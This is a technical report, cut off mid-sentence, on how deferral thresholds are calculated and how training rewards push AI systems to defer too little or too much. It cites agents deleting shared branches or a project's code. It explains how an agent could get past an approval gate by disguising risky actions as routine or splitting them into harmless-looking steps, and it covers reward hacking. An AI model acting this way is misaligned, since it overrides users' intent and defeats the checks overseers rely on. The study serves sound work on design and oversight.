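# Incentive problems when a learning system helps set its own deferral threshold

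## What a deferral threshold is and how the right one is calculated

A deferral threshold is the level of confidence below which an automated system hands a decision to a person or some other expert. The idea comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in 1970. It matters wherever a confident mistake can do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis, product inspection and, more recently, software agents that run commands on people's computers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that most machine-learning models always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be wrong. For a system that can defer, setting the threshold is difficult while the system is still learning, because the training that improves it at its task can also change how readily it hands cases over.

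### The parts of the decision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of its agents' mistakes. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a code base. Some copies of branches sit on the user's own machine and others on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Users of other products report similar mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a complaint from a person who asked the coding assistant Copilot to delete the files it had created and lost all the project's code.

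The decision to delete has four parts. The *action* is the delete command. The *confidence score* is the system's estimate of p, the probability that the action is right, meaning here that the user really wants those branches deleted. The *threshold*, written τ, is the score below which the system does not act alone. The *reviewer*, usually the user but sometimes a second model, handles the cases that fall below it. A component called the gate compares the score with the threshold and allows the action, blocks it or sends it to the reviewer. Few agents compute p and τ as explicit numbers. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) argue that agents still make this decision, since an agent that makes a change has in effect chosen to act rather than ask.

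*Deferral* means handing a case to someone who then decides it, and *escalation* is deferral in which a system working on a task passes a decision up to a person. In a *permission request*, the agent has already chosen what to do, and the user only approves or rejects that action. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces an instruction to check with the user in this way before deleting files, dropping database tables or overwriting shared history. If nobody is there to answer, the action may not happen. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, when a scripted run has no permission mode set, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the user has approved it in advance.

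The term *abstention* does not specify who or what takes over. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines it as refusal to answer, and includes milder forms such as expressing uncertainty. The user is still left with the question. Doku (2026) notes in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that abstaining in a recommender system often means falling back on a default ranking, whereas research on deferral usually assumes a human expert and models how good that expert is. The same calculation applies to all these cases because they differ mainly in how much loss the fallback incurs.

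### The cost-minimizing rule

Suppose that a wrong action costs c_e, a review costs c_r and a right action costs nothing. A system that acts with probability p of being right faces an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_e. If it defers, it pays c_r whatever happens, assuming for the moment that the reviewer never errs. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p)·c_e < c_r,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − c_r/c_e = τ*.

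DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, when the system's probabilities are accurate, no other threshold minimizes expected cost. If an error costs 9 and a review costs 1, then τ* = 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. At p = 0.95, acting costs 0.45 on average, less than half the cost of a review. At p = 0.80, acting costs 1.8, so the system should ask. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is the same if errors cost $900 and reviews cost $100. If a review costs as much as an error, τ* falls to zero and the system never has a reason to ask.

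This is Chow's rule. Its loss-based form usually assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to a rejection, so the system acts when p is above 1 − c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, take c = 0.2 and observe that once p is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. For this decision, the score only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold.

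Researchers who train language models tend to write the rule in rewards: +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which beats zero when

p > λ/(1 + λ) = τ*,

the form that Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, use. To see that the two forms agree, measure everything from a correct answer. Abstaining forfeits 1 point, so c_r = 1. A wrong answer forfeits the point and pays the penalty as well, so c_e = 1 + λ. An error cost of 9 therefore corresponds to λ = 8, and 8/9 is again 0.89. It is easy to slip here and use λ = 9, which stands for an error cost of 10.

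| Cost of an error, in reviews | Equivalent penalty λ | Threshold τ* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.98 |

The top row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which "I don't know" never scores better than a guess. The second row is the scheme of +1, −1 and 0. Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that this scheme fixes the threshold at one half however hard the questions are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, instead choose the threshold first and derive the penalty from it. They propose stating a confidence target t in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which makes the penalty 9 for a target of 0.9. (For 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) A designer can also leave wrong answers at 0 and reward abstention.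 If a right answer earns 1 and abstaining earns r, the threshold is r. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a fixed reward for stopping in this way to control how often a model abstains.

Any deferral threshold implies how bad an error is compared with a review, even if nobody has estimated this. If a system acts whenever p exceeds τ, an error counts as 1/(1 − τ) times as bad as a review, so at a threshold of 0.5 it counts as twice as bad. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two common ways to avoid making the estimate. One is to fix the *coverage*, the share of cases that the system handles itself, and minimize errors within it. The other is to fix a tolerable error rate and maximize coverage. Both produce a threshold, so a firm that insists on 95% coverage is also implicitly deciding how bad an error is compared with a review.

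*Under-escalation* means acting on cases the system should have deferred given the true costs, and *over-escalation* means deferring cases it should have acted on. Suppose an error costs 9 and a review costs 1. A system with a threshold of 0.6 will act alone at p = 0.7, at an expected cost of 2.7, when a review would have cost 1. A system with a threshold of 0.97 will defer at p = 0.95, at a cost of 1, when acting would have had an expected cost of 0.45. The waste per case is c_e·|p − τ*| for both errors, but over-escalation can waste at most the cost of one review per case, while acting on a case the system is certain to get wrong wastes 8. The small wastes from over-escalation still add up when most cases are easy, and a system that defers every case saves no work.

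### Costs that vary and reviewers who err

A single value of τ* is correct only if every error costs the same, which is not true for coding agents. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the command `make clean && make`, which is meant to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one workspace it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, where the project's configuration file defines "clean" differently, the same command deletes the source code and the project's history. If a review costs 1 and a mistake costs 2 in the first workspace and 1,000 in the second, the thresholds should be 0.5 and 0.999. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm on a scale from 0 to 10, with an overwritten scratch file at 0 and rows deleted from a production database at 7. The cost of review can also vary,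 so the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) makes the rejection cost a function of the case, c(x), which gives each case its own threshold.

The reviewer also makes mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can pass its work to a larger one, which is right with probability q. Deferring now costs c_r + (1 − q)·c_e, and the final threshold becomes q − c_r/c_e, which equals τ* when q = 1. With c_e = 9, c_r = 1 and a reviewer who is right nine times in ten, the threshold drops from 0.89 to 0.79. Shaikh's formula treats q as the same for every case. If the reviewer instead approves whatever the system proposes, a reviewed action is right exactly as often as an unreviewed one, so q equals p and each review adds c_r without preventing any errors. Real reviewers may be close to this. Anthropic reports that users approve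 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove inattention.

### Calibration

The derivation assumed that the system is *calibrated*, meaning that its score equals its true chance of being right. A calibrated system is right in nine out of ten of the cases it scores at 0.9.

If the score overstates the true probability p by a fixed amount μ, the system acts when p + μ > τ*, which is the same as p > τ* − μ. With τ* at 0.89 and an overstatement of 0.10, it acts whenever p exceeds 0.79, as a calibrated system would if its threshold were set too low. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the system is overconfident or underconfident.

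Someone who sees only which cases the system hands over cannot tell an inflated score from a low threshold, but an experiment can separate the two. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave language models an outside estimate of how likely each prediction was to be accurate, then looked for the estimate at which each model switched from escalating to acting. Across eight models, this switch point ranged from about 53% to above 90%. They then removed the estimate and compared escalation rates, which let them infer how accurate each model implicitly judged its own predictions to be.

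Calibration is not sufficient either, because the score also has to separate the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.89 it defers every case. Doku proves that raising the threshold reliably improves accuracy on the remaining cases only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it, and finds that this condition can fail in ordinary use. On film ratings split by date, raising the threshold lowered accuracy as often with a score based on the amount of past data as with random abstention. Shaikh likewise warns against treating a model's internal signals, such as how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, as a direct measure of its chance of being right. A model can be confidently wrong, so labelled examples are needed to establish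 how the signal relates to success. In Shaikh's analysis, the calibration of the resulting estimate limits the excess loss, and improving calibration helps more than refining the decision rule.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

A *policy* gives each available action a probability in each situation. In a language model, the actions are words or pieces of words, and the policy is the model itself. A *reward* is the number that training attaches to an outcome, such as +1 for a correct answer. *Reinforcement learning* runs the policy, scores the results and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make higher-scoring behaviour more probable. It usually does this by policy gradient, a long series of small steps, each in a direction that raises the expected reward. None of these steps computes τ*. Chow's rule describes the behaviour that would earn the most reward,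 but a learner may not reach it.

In *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, the trainer samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, with λ = 8, a group of eight samples might contain five correct answers, one wrong answer and two that say "I don't know". The average reward is then (5 − 8)/8, or −0.375. The correct answers get an advantage of about +0.47, the wrong one −2.62 and the abstentions +0.13, so training makes abstaining on this question slightly more likely. This agrees with Chow's rule, because five of the six attempts were correct, and that accuracy of 0.83 is below the threshold of 0.89.

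The *KL penalty* keeps a model close to the one it started from. It subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. The penalty helps preserve the model's existing abilities, but it also helps preserve its habits, so a model that began by answering everything is somewhat harder to train to abstain. The way a method is built can remove this effect. *Knowing When to Quit* adds a new stop symbol to which the starting model gives no probability, which leaves the divergence undefined there. The method therefore computes the penalty only over the other symbols, so the penalty doesn't directly limit how often the model stops.

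In the simplest classifier, an engineer sets τ by hand and training changes only the score. A language model that may say "I don't know", or an agent that may ask first, often has no separate threshold to set. The same weights produce the answer, the confidence in it and the choice to hand over, so an update that improves one can shift the others. Training could also change the action, if an agent learned to prefer steps that need no approval, and the reviewer's verdict, if the wording of a request affected whether a person said yes. It therefore matters which of the four parts training can change, and toward what.

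## How an incomplete reward teaches a system to defer too little

Training pushes a system toward the deferral threshold that earns the most reward. Chow's rule still gives that threshold, but it uses the reward's penalties for errors and reviews, which may not match the actual burdens on people. If the reward undercounts the harm from errors or penalizes reviews too heavily, the highest-scoring system defers too few cases, and more effective training brings the system closer to that behavior.

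### The threshold that earns the most reward

Write ĉ_e and ĉ_r for the costs of an error and a review as they appear in the reward. The threshold that maximizes reward is then

τ_R = 1 − ĉ_r/ĉ_e.

Suppose the reward includes only a share d of errors and charges k times the true cost of each review. Then

1 − τ_R = (k/d)·(1 − τ*).

If the reward counts only half of all errors (d = 0.5) and half the cost of each review (k = 0.5), the threshold is still correct, because the reward affects it only through k/d. Once k/d reaches c_e/c_r, the ratio of error cost to review cost, the threshold falls to zero and the system never defers.

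Take an error cost of 9 and a review cost of 1 again, and let p be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A system with threshold τ defers a share τ of its cases. It acts on the rest and gets (1 − τ)²/2 of all cases wrong, so the true cost per case is

C(τ) = τ + 9(1 − τ)²/2.

At the right threshold of 0.89, the true cost per case is 0.94. If people notice only one error in three, the system's average penalty for an error is 3 instead of 9, and the threshold that maximizes reward drops to 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The true cost then rises to 1.17. Sending every case to a reviewer would cost 1.00, so the firm would do better to switch the automation off. If the designer also doubles the penalty for reviews, the threshold falls to 0.33 and the true cost rises to 2.33.

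| Reward | Threshold | Cases handled alone | Wrong actions per 100 cases | True cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches true costs | 0.89 | 11% | 0.6 | 0.94 |
| Includes one error in three | 0.67 | 33% | 5.6 | 1.17 |
| Same, with reviews at double price | 0.33 | 67% | 22.2 | 2.33 |
| (Every case reviewed) | 1 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| (No case reviewed) | 0 | 100% | 50 | 4.50 |

An engineer who watches only the reward will see an improvement. When only the errors that people notice are counted, lowering the threshold from 0.89 to 0.67 cuts the cost per case from 0.91 to 0.83, and the system handles three times as many cases.

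Small gaps do little harm, because the excess cost in this example grows with the square of the distance between τ_R and τ*. If people notice nine errors in ten, the excess is less than a thousandth of a review. The even spread of p also makes the example harsher than most real work. Suppose instead that four cases in five have p = 0.99 and the rest follow the even spread. The threshold moves just as far as before, but the three rewards then produce true costs of 0.26, 0.31 and 0.54. These are all well below the cost of reviewing everything, so the automation is still worth having.

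### Costs that rewards leave out

For coding agents, the reward is often whether a change passes automated tests, and tests miss a lot. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed code changes that a benchmark's automated grader had scored as correct. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The Decoder reports that they looked at 296 AI contributions and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, many for functional faults rather than style. Some of those rejections would have mattered little, but an agent that earns full reward for a faulty change gains no reward by asking about it first.

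Other harms affect people outside the exchange, or appear after the episode (one attempt at a task, from instruction to score) ends. If a coding agent deletes branches from a shared server, its user may see a tidy list of branches and approve the work. A colleague might discover the loss a week later, after the score is final.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses omissions of this kind in general. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being but reward only the first two. Total value rises for a while and then falls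 below its starting point. The paper also gives conditions under which any omission eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss. The threshold example is milder because its loss cannot exceed 4.50 per case, the loss from never deferring. This limit would not hold if the agent could also choose actions whose unrewarded harm is unbounded.

Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar result from economics in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They build on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, in which employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. They prove that an AI system optimized against an evaluation that covers only some dimensions of quality will put too little effort into the others, and they call this a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug. They expect the problem to worsen as agents gain tools, because the number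 of possible tool interactions grows faster than the budget for checking them.

An incomplete reward can sometimes be corrected when it affects only the deferral threshold. A designer who knows that people miss two errors in three can triple the penalty for the errors they do notice, which restores the right ratio between the penalties for errors and for deferring without measuring anything new. This fails when the missed errors cluster. Suppose users notice every error in half the cases and none in the other half, and the designer doubles the penalty. A system that can tell the two kinds of case apart will use a threshold of 0.94 where users notice errors and zero where they don't. Its true loss averages 2.73 per case. Users could easily notice mistaken deletions at different rates on their own machines and on a shared server.

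#### Charges for asking

Designers also put a price on questions, usually for a good reason. *Learning to Trust*, for instance, which concerns agents that may request suggestions, adds a cost for each request and caps their number in order to spare the people who answer. The difficulty is in choosing the price. *PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people with a series of tasks, gives 1 for correctly going ahead without a question, −1 for wrongly going ahead, 1 − c_ask for a necessary question and −c_ask for an unnecessary one. If s is the probability that going ahead is correct, it earns 2s − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − s − c_ask. Going ahead therefore pays when

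s > (2 − c_ask)/3.

Even with no penalty for asking, the threshold stays at 0.67, because a system that asks unnecessarily loses the point it would have earned by acting correctly. That threshold is right only if a wrong action is three times as bad as a needless interruption. A penalty of 0.5 per question lowers the threshold to 0.5.

The penalty for requesting help sometimes reflects how scarce help is rather than any harm done by asking. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a helper to decide when a small language model doing simulated household tasks should get assistance, for example from a stronger model. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each request subtracted r, which they adjusted to keep requests within a budget. On the harder tasks, the model succeeded 30% of the time without help. With a high r, the helper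 made 0.4 requests per task and success rose to 47.5%. With a middling r, it made 1.0 request per task and success reached 62.5%. With a low r, it made 2.2 requests per task and success was 60%, one fewer of the 40 tasks tested. The reward also treats every failure the same, however much damage it does.

A penalty for asking can delay questions as well as suppress them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) work out when an agent should stop searching old records for a missing detail and ask its user. In one example, where each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less. At 8 it should ask only after three failed searches, and at 60 only after six, even though the sixth has only about a 2% chance of success. These policies are right if the penalty matches the actual burden of an interruption. If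 a designer sets it at 60 when the true figure is 1.5, the agent will learn to keep searching long after it should have asked.

#### Completed tasks and absent reviewers

Scoring by tasks completed creates a larger gap. If a finished task earns 1 and everything else earns 0, acting earns p on average and handing the task over earns 0, so the system gains by acting whenever p is above zero. The same incentive leads a language model to guess when it could say "I don't know". Giving credit for tasks that a person finishes after a handover would narrow the gap, but it requires someone to be available to finish them.

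During training, there is often nobody to answer the agent's questions. Under Shaikh's threshold, an agent should ask a helper who is right with probability q when its own confidence is below q − c_r/c_e. If the score treats an unfinished task as a failed one, an unanswered question is equivalent to q = 0. The threshold is then negative, so asking is never worthwhile. The same agent might later work for a user who answers correctly nine times in ten, for whom the right threshold is 0.79.

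Designers can reward the question itself instead of waiting for an answer. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), an exploring robot gets +1 for an unanswered alert if it really was stuck. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests agents that have a tool for consulting a person, rewards each question and also how much of what needed asking the questions have covered by the end. One condition in the reward is meant to rule out policies that never ask. The gains from training carried over between domains, and *HiL-Bench* concludes that judgment about asking is "undertrained rather than untrainable".

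### Three routes to the same behaviour

When people notice one error in three, acting earns more reward than deferring whenever p is above 0.67. Training can produce that behaviour by lowering the threshold τ from 0.89 to 0.67 while the confidence scores stay accurate. It can also produce it by leaving τ at 0.89 and inflating the scores by 0.22.

The remaining route is to change what the gate scores. An agent might describe a deletion as routine cleanup, split one large change into steps that each look harmless, or put a risky command inside a script. The threshold and the scoring method stay the same, but the score goes up because the gate is scoring a different description or action.

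All three routes lead to the same choices about when to act, so they earn the same reward, and training will tend to change whichever part is easiest to change. An engineer can close one route by fixing τ at 0.89 in code. But if the agent's own weights produce the confidence score, the reward still favours a higher score, and the 0.89 no longer means what the engineer intended. Moving the scoring to a separate model that training never adjusts closes that route too, but the agent still writes the descriptions and commands that the model reads, so training can raise the score by changing those. Correcting the reward removes the incentive to use any of the three routes.

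Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, agents will go from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, though they offer only a partial formal analysis. Learning to disguise an action from the gate takes much less capability, because the agent only has to try a few different wordings during training and be rewarded for the ones that get through.

### Rewards that produce too much deferral

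The same formula can also make the system defer too much. If the system's reward omits the cost of review, τ_R is 1 and the system defers every case it has any doubt about. When p is spread evenly, this raises the cost per case only slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00. With the easier mix, where four in five cases have p = 0.99, the cost rises from 0.26 to 1.00.

Some rewards go further and give a bonus for deferral. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, progress without help earns +1, while progress after a person intervenes earns 1 plus 10 times a number between one half and one, which is more than 6. An alert that proves unnecessary or useless earns −1. A robot that could have advanced alone therefore gains by raising an alert whenever help is more than about 29% likely to come and work. How often a trained robot does this depends on how people respond to it.

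A strict grader has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that coding tests can be overly strict because their writers meant them to check one specific change, not every valid solution. Suppose a reward applies the full error penalty to 5% of correct actions. The threshold then rises from 0.89 to 0.94. If the reward wrongly penalizes one correct action in nine, even an action that is certain to be right has the same expected penalty as a review, so the system has no reason to act.

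Models can also escalate too often when the incentive strongly favors answering alone. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions that they could answer themselves or pass to an expert. At the highest penalty for consulting the expert, a correct expert answer earned at most −0.5 points, while answering alone earned 0 or 1. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. Part of the problem was arithmetic. All seven could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers, but when they had to work out which action would score higher from stated accuracies and penalties, they were right only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time.

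This result shows that a model's initial tendencies can outweigh incentives stated in a prompt. It doesn't contradict the derivation, which concerns penalties applied during training. Fine-tuning three of the models on this choice cut their regret (the points lost by choosing the worse option) by 59% to 87%, but it also made their decisions less consistent between conditions in which consulting had the same expected score.

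### Human gatekeepers

Operations researchers have studied a version of this problem in firms, where a gatekeeper is a front-line worker who can either try to solve a customer's problem or refer it to a specialist. In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2020) explain that the best referral rate depends on the cost of failing to solve the problem (c_e here) and on how complex customers' needs are (the spread of p). In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) consider a gatekeeper who knows their own ability and the difficulty of each case, when the firm knows neither. They show that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result, and that the firm may also need to pay for customer volume.

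Pay by volume can encourage referrals when time is short. In *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma*, Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021) paid participants 100 points for each request they resolved within a time budget. A first attempt took 10 units of time and worked half the time. A second attempt always worked but, in one version, took another 30 units. Transferring every request after a failed first attempt earned an average of 5 points per unit of time, while persisting earned 4, so the pay favoured transferring. An agent scored on tasks completed per hour would have the same incentive if handing over took no time and the reward ignored the specialist's time.

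Hathaway and colleagues then deducted 10 points per transfer from some participants. Transfers fell by more than the payoffs justified, by 14.4 percentage points when both choices earned the same, but the effect nearly vanished when one choice was clearly better. Their interest in the question came from a US bank's call centre, which in 2018 began to count transfers in the scores that determined bonuses and shifts. Within six months, the median transfer rate for one type of request fell from 13.6% to 8.9%. This before-and-after comparison can't show how many of the avoided transfers customers needed.

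*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper, argues that giving the routing decision to an algorithm eliminates the distortion caused by a gatekeeper's private incentives, but loses what a person learns by talking to the customer. That is plausible for a rule that the firm writes down. But if the firm trains the algorithm on volume or on noticed errors, the reward reintroduces the distortion.

### When there is no incentive problem

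If the reward matches the true losses and the system is calibrated, acting on a case below τ* instead of deferring lowers expected reward, whether the system does so by moving the threshold, inflating the score or disguising the action. A designer could then safely let training set the threshold, provided that training finds the best policy.

A poorly calibrated system with a complete reward still makes mistakes, but they lower its reward, so further training tends to correct them. Training may correct the system's decisions without correcting its confidence score. Suppose the system learns to report 0.95 for cases with a 0.89 chance of being right, and learns a threshold of 0.95 to match. It makes the right decisions, but its score will mislead anyone who reads it as a probability.

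DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether a model can follow the right rule when its training includes the right costs. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on worked examples that calculated the expected cost of acting, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as escalating. The model then chose correctly in every test except one where the two options cost exactly the same. It did equally well on film ratings, which were not in its training data. Each case came with an outside estimate of accuracy. Without that estimate, the model made up its own figures and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

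## Learning to predict and to defer at the same time

So far, this report has treated the system's accuracy as fixed and let training change only the point at which the system hands over a case. In *learning to defer*, training shapes both the predictor and a *rejector*, which decides whether the predictor or an expert handles each case. Most of this research concerns classifiers, which assign each case one of a fixed set of labels. Training minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward, but the penalties in the loss have the same effect.

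### The joint loss and its best rule

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer to experts who can make mistakes. One of their examples is a system that screens for melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. If the system does badly on melanomas without pigment, it should pass those patients on under Chow's rule. But the doctor may do even worse on them, in which case the system should answer even though its confidence is low.

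Their loss charges the system for its own error when it answers, and for the expert's error plus a fixed fee when it defers. If every error counts as 1, the loss on one case is

(1 − r)·[model wrong] + r·([expert wrong] + c),

where r is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it acts, each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true, and c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error, c_r/c_e. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for c = 0, which is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. With a fee, the system should defer when

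q(x) − c > p(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the model's and the expert's chances of being right on case x. This is Shaikh's threshold again, except that q now varies from case to case.

Suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.90 chance. Subtracting a deferral cost of 0.05 from the expert's 0.90 leaves 0.85, which is higher than the model's 0.80, so the system should defer. With a deferral cost of 0.15, the result is 0.75, so the system should act. If an error costs 9 and a review costs 1, the deferral cost c is 1/9, or about 0.11, and the system should act because the expected cost of acting is 1.8, compared with 1.9 for deferring.

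If the true cost is 0.05 and the designer sets it to 0.15 in the loss, the system will act on this case and on every other case where the expert's advantage is between 0.05 and 0.15. This is an incentive problem, and better training won't correct it. In an estimation problem, the loss contains the right cost, but training produces a poor estimate of p, of q or of which option has the lower expected loss.

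Most of the literature sets the deferral cost to zero, as Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) note in *To Ask or Not to Ask*. This encourages too much deferral wherever reviews aren't free. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a simulated annotator who was right about 95% of the time. Their best joint system reached 96.3% accuracy and handled 52% of the images itself. A simpler system, which trained the classifier separately and deferred whenever the expert seemed more likely to be right, reached 95.1% and handled 79%. If an error costs as much as nine reviews, the simpler system costs the equivalent of 65 reviews per 100 images, and the joint system 82. The joint system is cheaper only when an error costs more than about 23 reviews. It would presumably have deferred less if its loss had included a deferral cost.

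### Making the loss trainable

A count of errors changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimize a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute meant to lead to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more label. The network gives every label, and deferral, a share s, and the shares add up to 1. For a case with true label y, the loss is

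−log s_y − [expert right]·log s_defer.

At the minimum of the loss, each label's share is its probability divided by 1 + q, and the share for deferral is q/(1 + q). If two labels have probabilities 0.80 and 0.20, and the expert is right with probability q = 0.90, the labels' shares are 0.42 and 0.11 and deferral's is 0.47. Deferral has the largest share, as it should when deferring carries no penalty.

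A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it with unlimited data and a flexible enough model leads to the best rule. Mozannar and Sontag prove that theirs is consistent. Real models are less flexible, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that minimizing a loss from this family over a restricted class of models may not find a predictor and rejector that together make no errors, even when the class contains such a pair.

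Mozannar and Sontag also let the designer multiply the first term by a weight, α, in cases where the expert was right. An α below 1 makes the network concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong, but it also moves the threshold. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.80, the expert with probability 0.60, and the expert's mistakes don't depend on the true label. With α = 0.5, the label's weight is 0.80 × (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.40) = 0.56 and deferral's weight is 0.60, so the system defers to the less accurate expert. With α = 2, the system instead keeps some cases that a more accurate expert should have. Mozannar and Sontag suggest choosing α by trial, and a designer who does so also sets the threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

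### Right costs, wrong decisions

A baseline that Mozannar and Sontag trained with their version of Madras and colleagues' loss learned never to defer on CIFAR-10. They explain that the classifier's loss on its training images fell toward zero while the expert's stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse. On new images, a classifier of this kind was right only about 90% of the time. The loss penalized errors correctly, but the network had memorized the training images, so the training loss reflected few of the errors it would make on new ones. The effect resembles that of a reward that omits most errors. Training the rejector on images the classifier had not seen would include those errors.

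Including a deferral cost can also make learning harder. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that a cost above zero makes the classifier *underfit*, meaning that it learns the labels poorly. In its general form, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate weights each option by the difference between the highest cost and that option's cost. When the expert is wrong, deferring costs 1 + c and a wrong label costs only 1, so every wrong label gets a weight of c. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.80, the expert is right with probability 0.90, and c = 0.15. With two labels, the best label gets 45% of the total expected weight and deferral gets 43%. With 1,000 labels, these shares shrink to 4.9% and 4.6%. The correct choice still has the larger share, but a network trained on limited data could easily get the comparison wrong when the gap is so small.

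Liu and colleagues show that using several experts causes underfitting even when the loss adds no penalty for deferring. The usual loss rewards deferral to every expert who was right, so a label's share becomes its probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With 20 experts who are each right 85% of the time, a label with a probability of 0.80 gets a share of 4.4%. One test used ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with simulated specialists in dog breeds. Going from 4 experts to 20 raised the error rate from 46% to 67% under one common loss and from 43% to 48% under another. An ideal system would do no worse with more experts, since it could ignore them.

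On MiceBone, an image dataset with human experts, increasing the number of experts from two to eight cut coverage from 61% to 44%. Some of that fall could be justified, because a larger pool contains more good experts. But the error rate also rose, from 15.2% to 16.7%, so the system was deferring more cases and getting worse results. Liu and colleagues address this by rewarding only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. With eight experts, this lowered the error rate to 13.4% and raised coverage to 61%.

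Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object that this remedy lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right, which can keep the system from deferring to a rare specialist. They estimate each expert's chance of being right separately from the label probabilities, so that a higher estimate for one expert doesn't lower the estimates for the labels or the other experts. On CIFAR-10 with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, their system was 91.9% accurate, compared with 90.8% for a classifier that couldn't defer, 85.9% for Liu and colleagues' method and 71.2% for the usual loss. Most of the methods they tested were less accurate than the classifier that couldn't defer.

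Some surrogates lead a system to choose wrongly however much data it has. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A system chooses between two experts and also decides whether to get extra information for the one it picks. The first expert's loss is 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it. The second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is therefore the first expert without the information. But a surrogate that multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the decision about information can end up scoring each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two losses. The first expert then scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second and incurs twice the loss it could have had. This happens even though all the losses are correct, because the first expert's score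 includes the 0.90 from an option the system would never have used.

### Coverage targets

When nobody can put a price on a review, a designer can fix the coverage instead. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained a network to predict and to abstain together at a chosen coverage. One output predicts the label and another gives a selection score, and the network answers if the score is above 0.5. The selective part of its loss is

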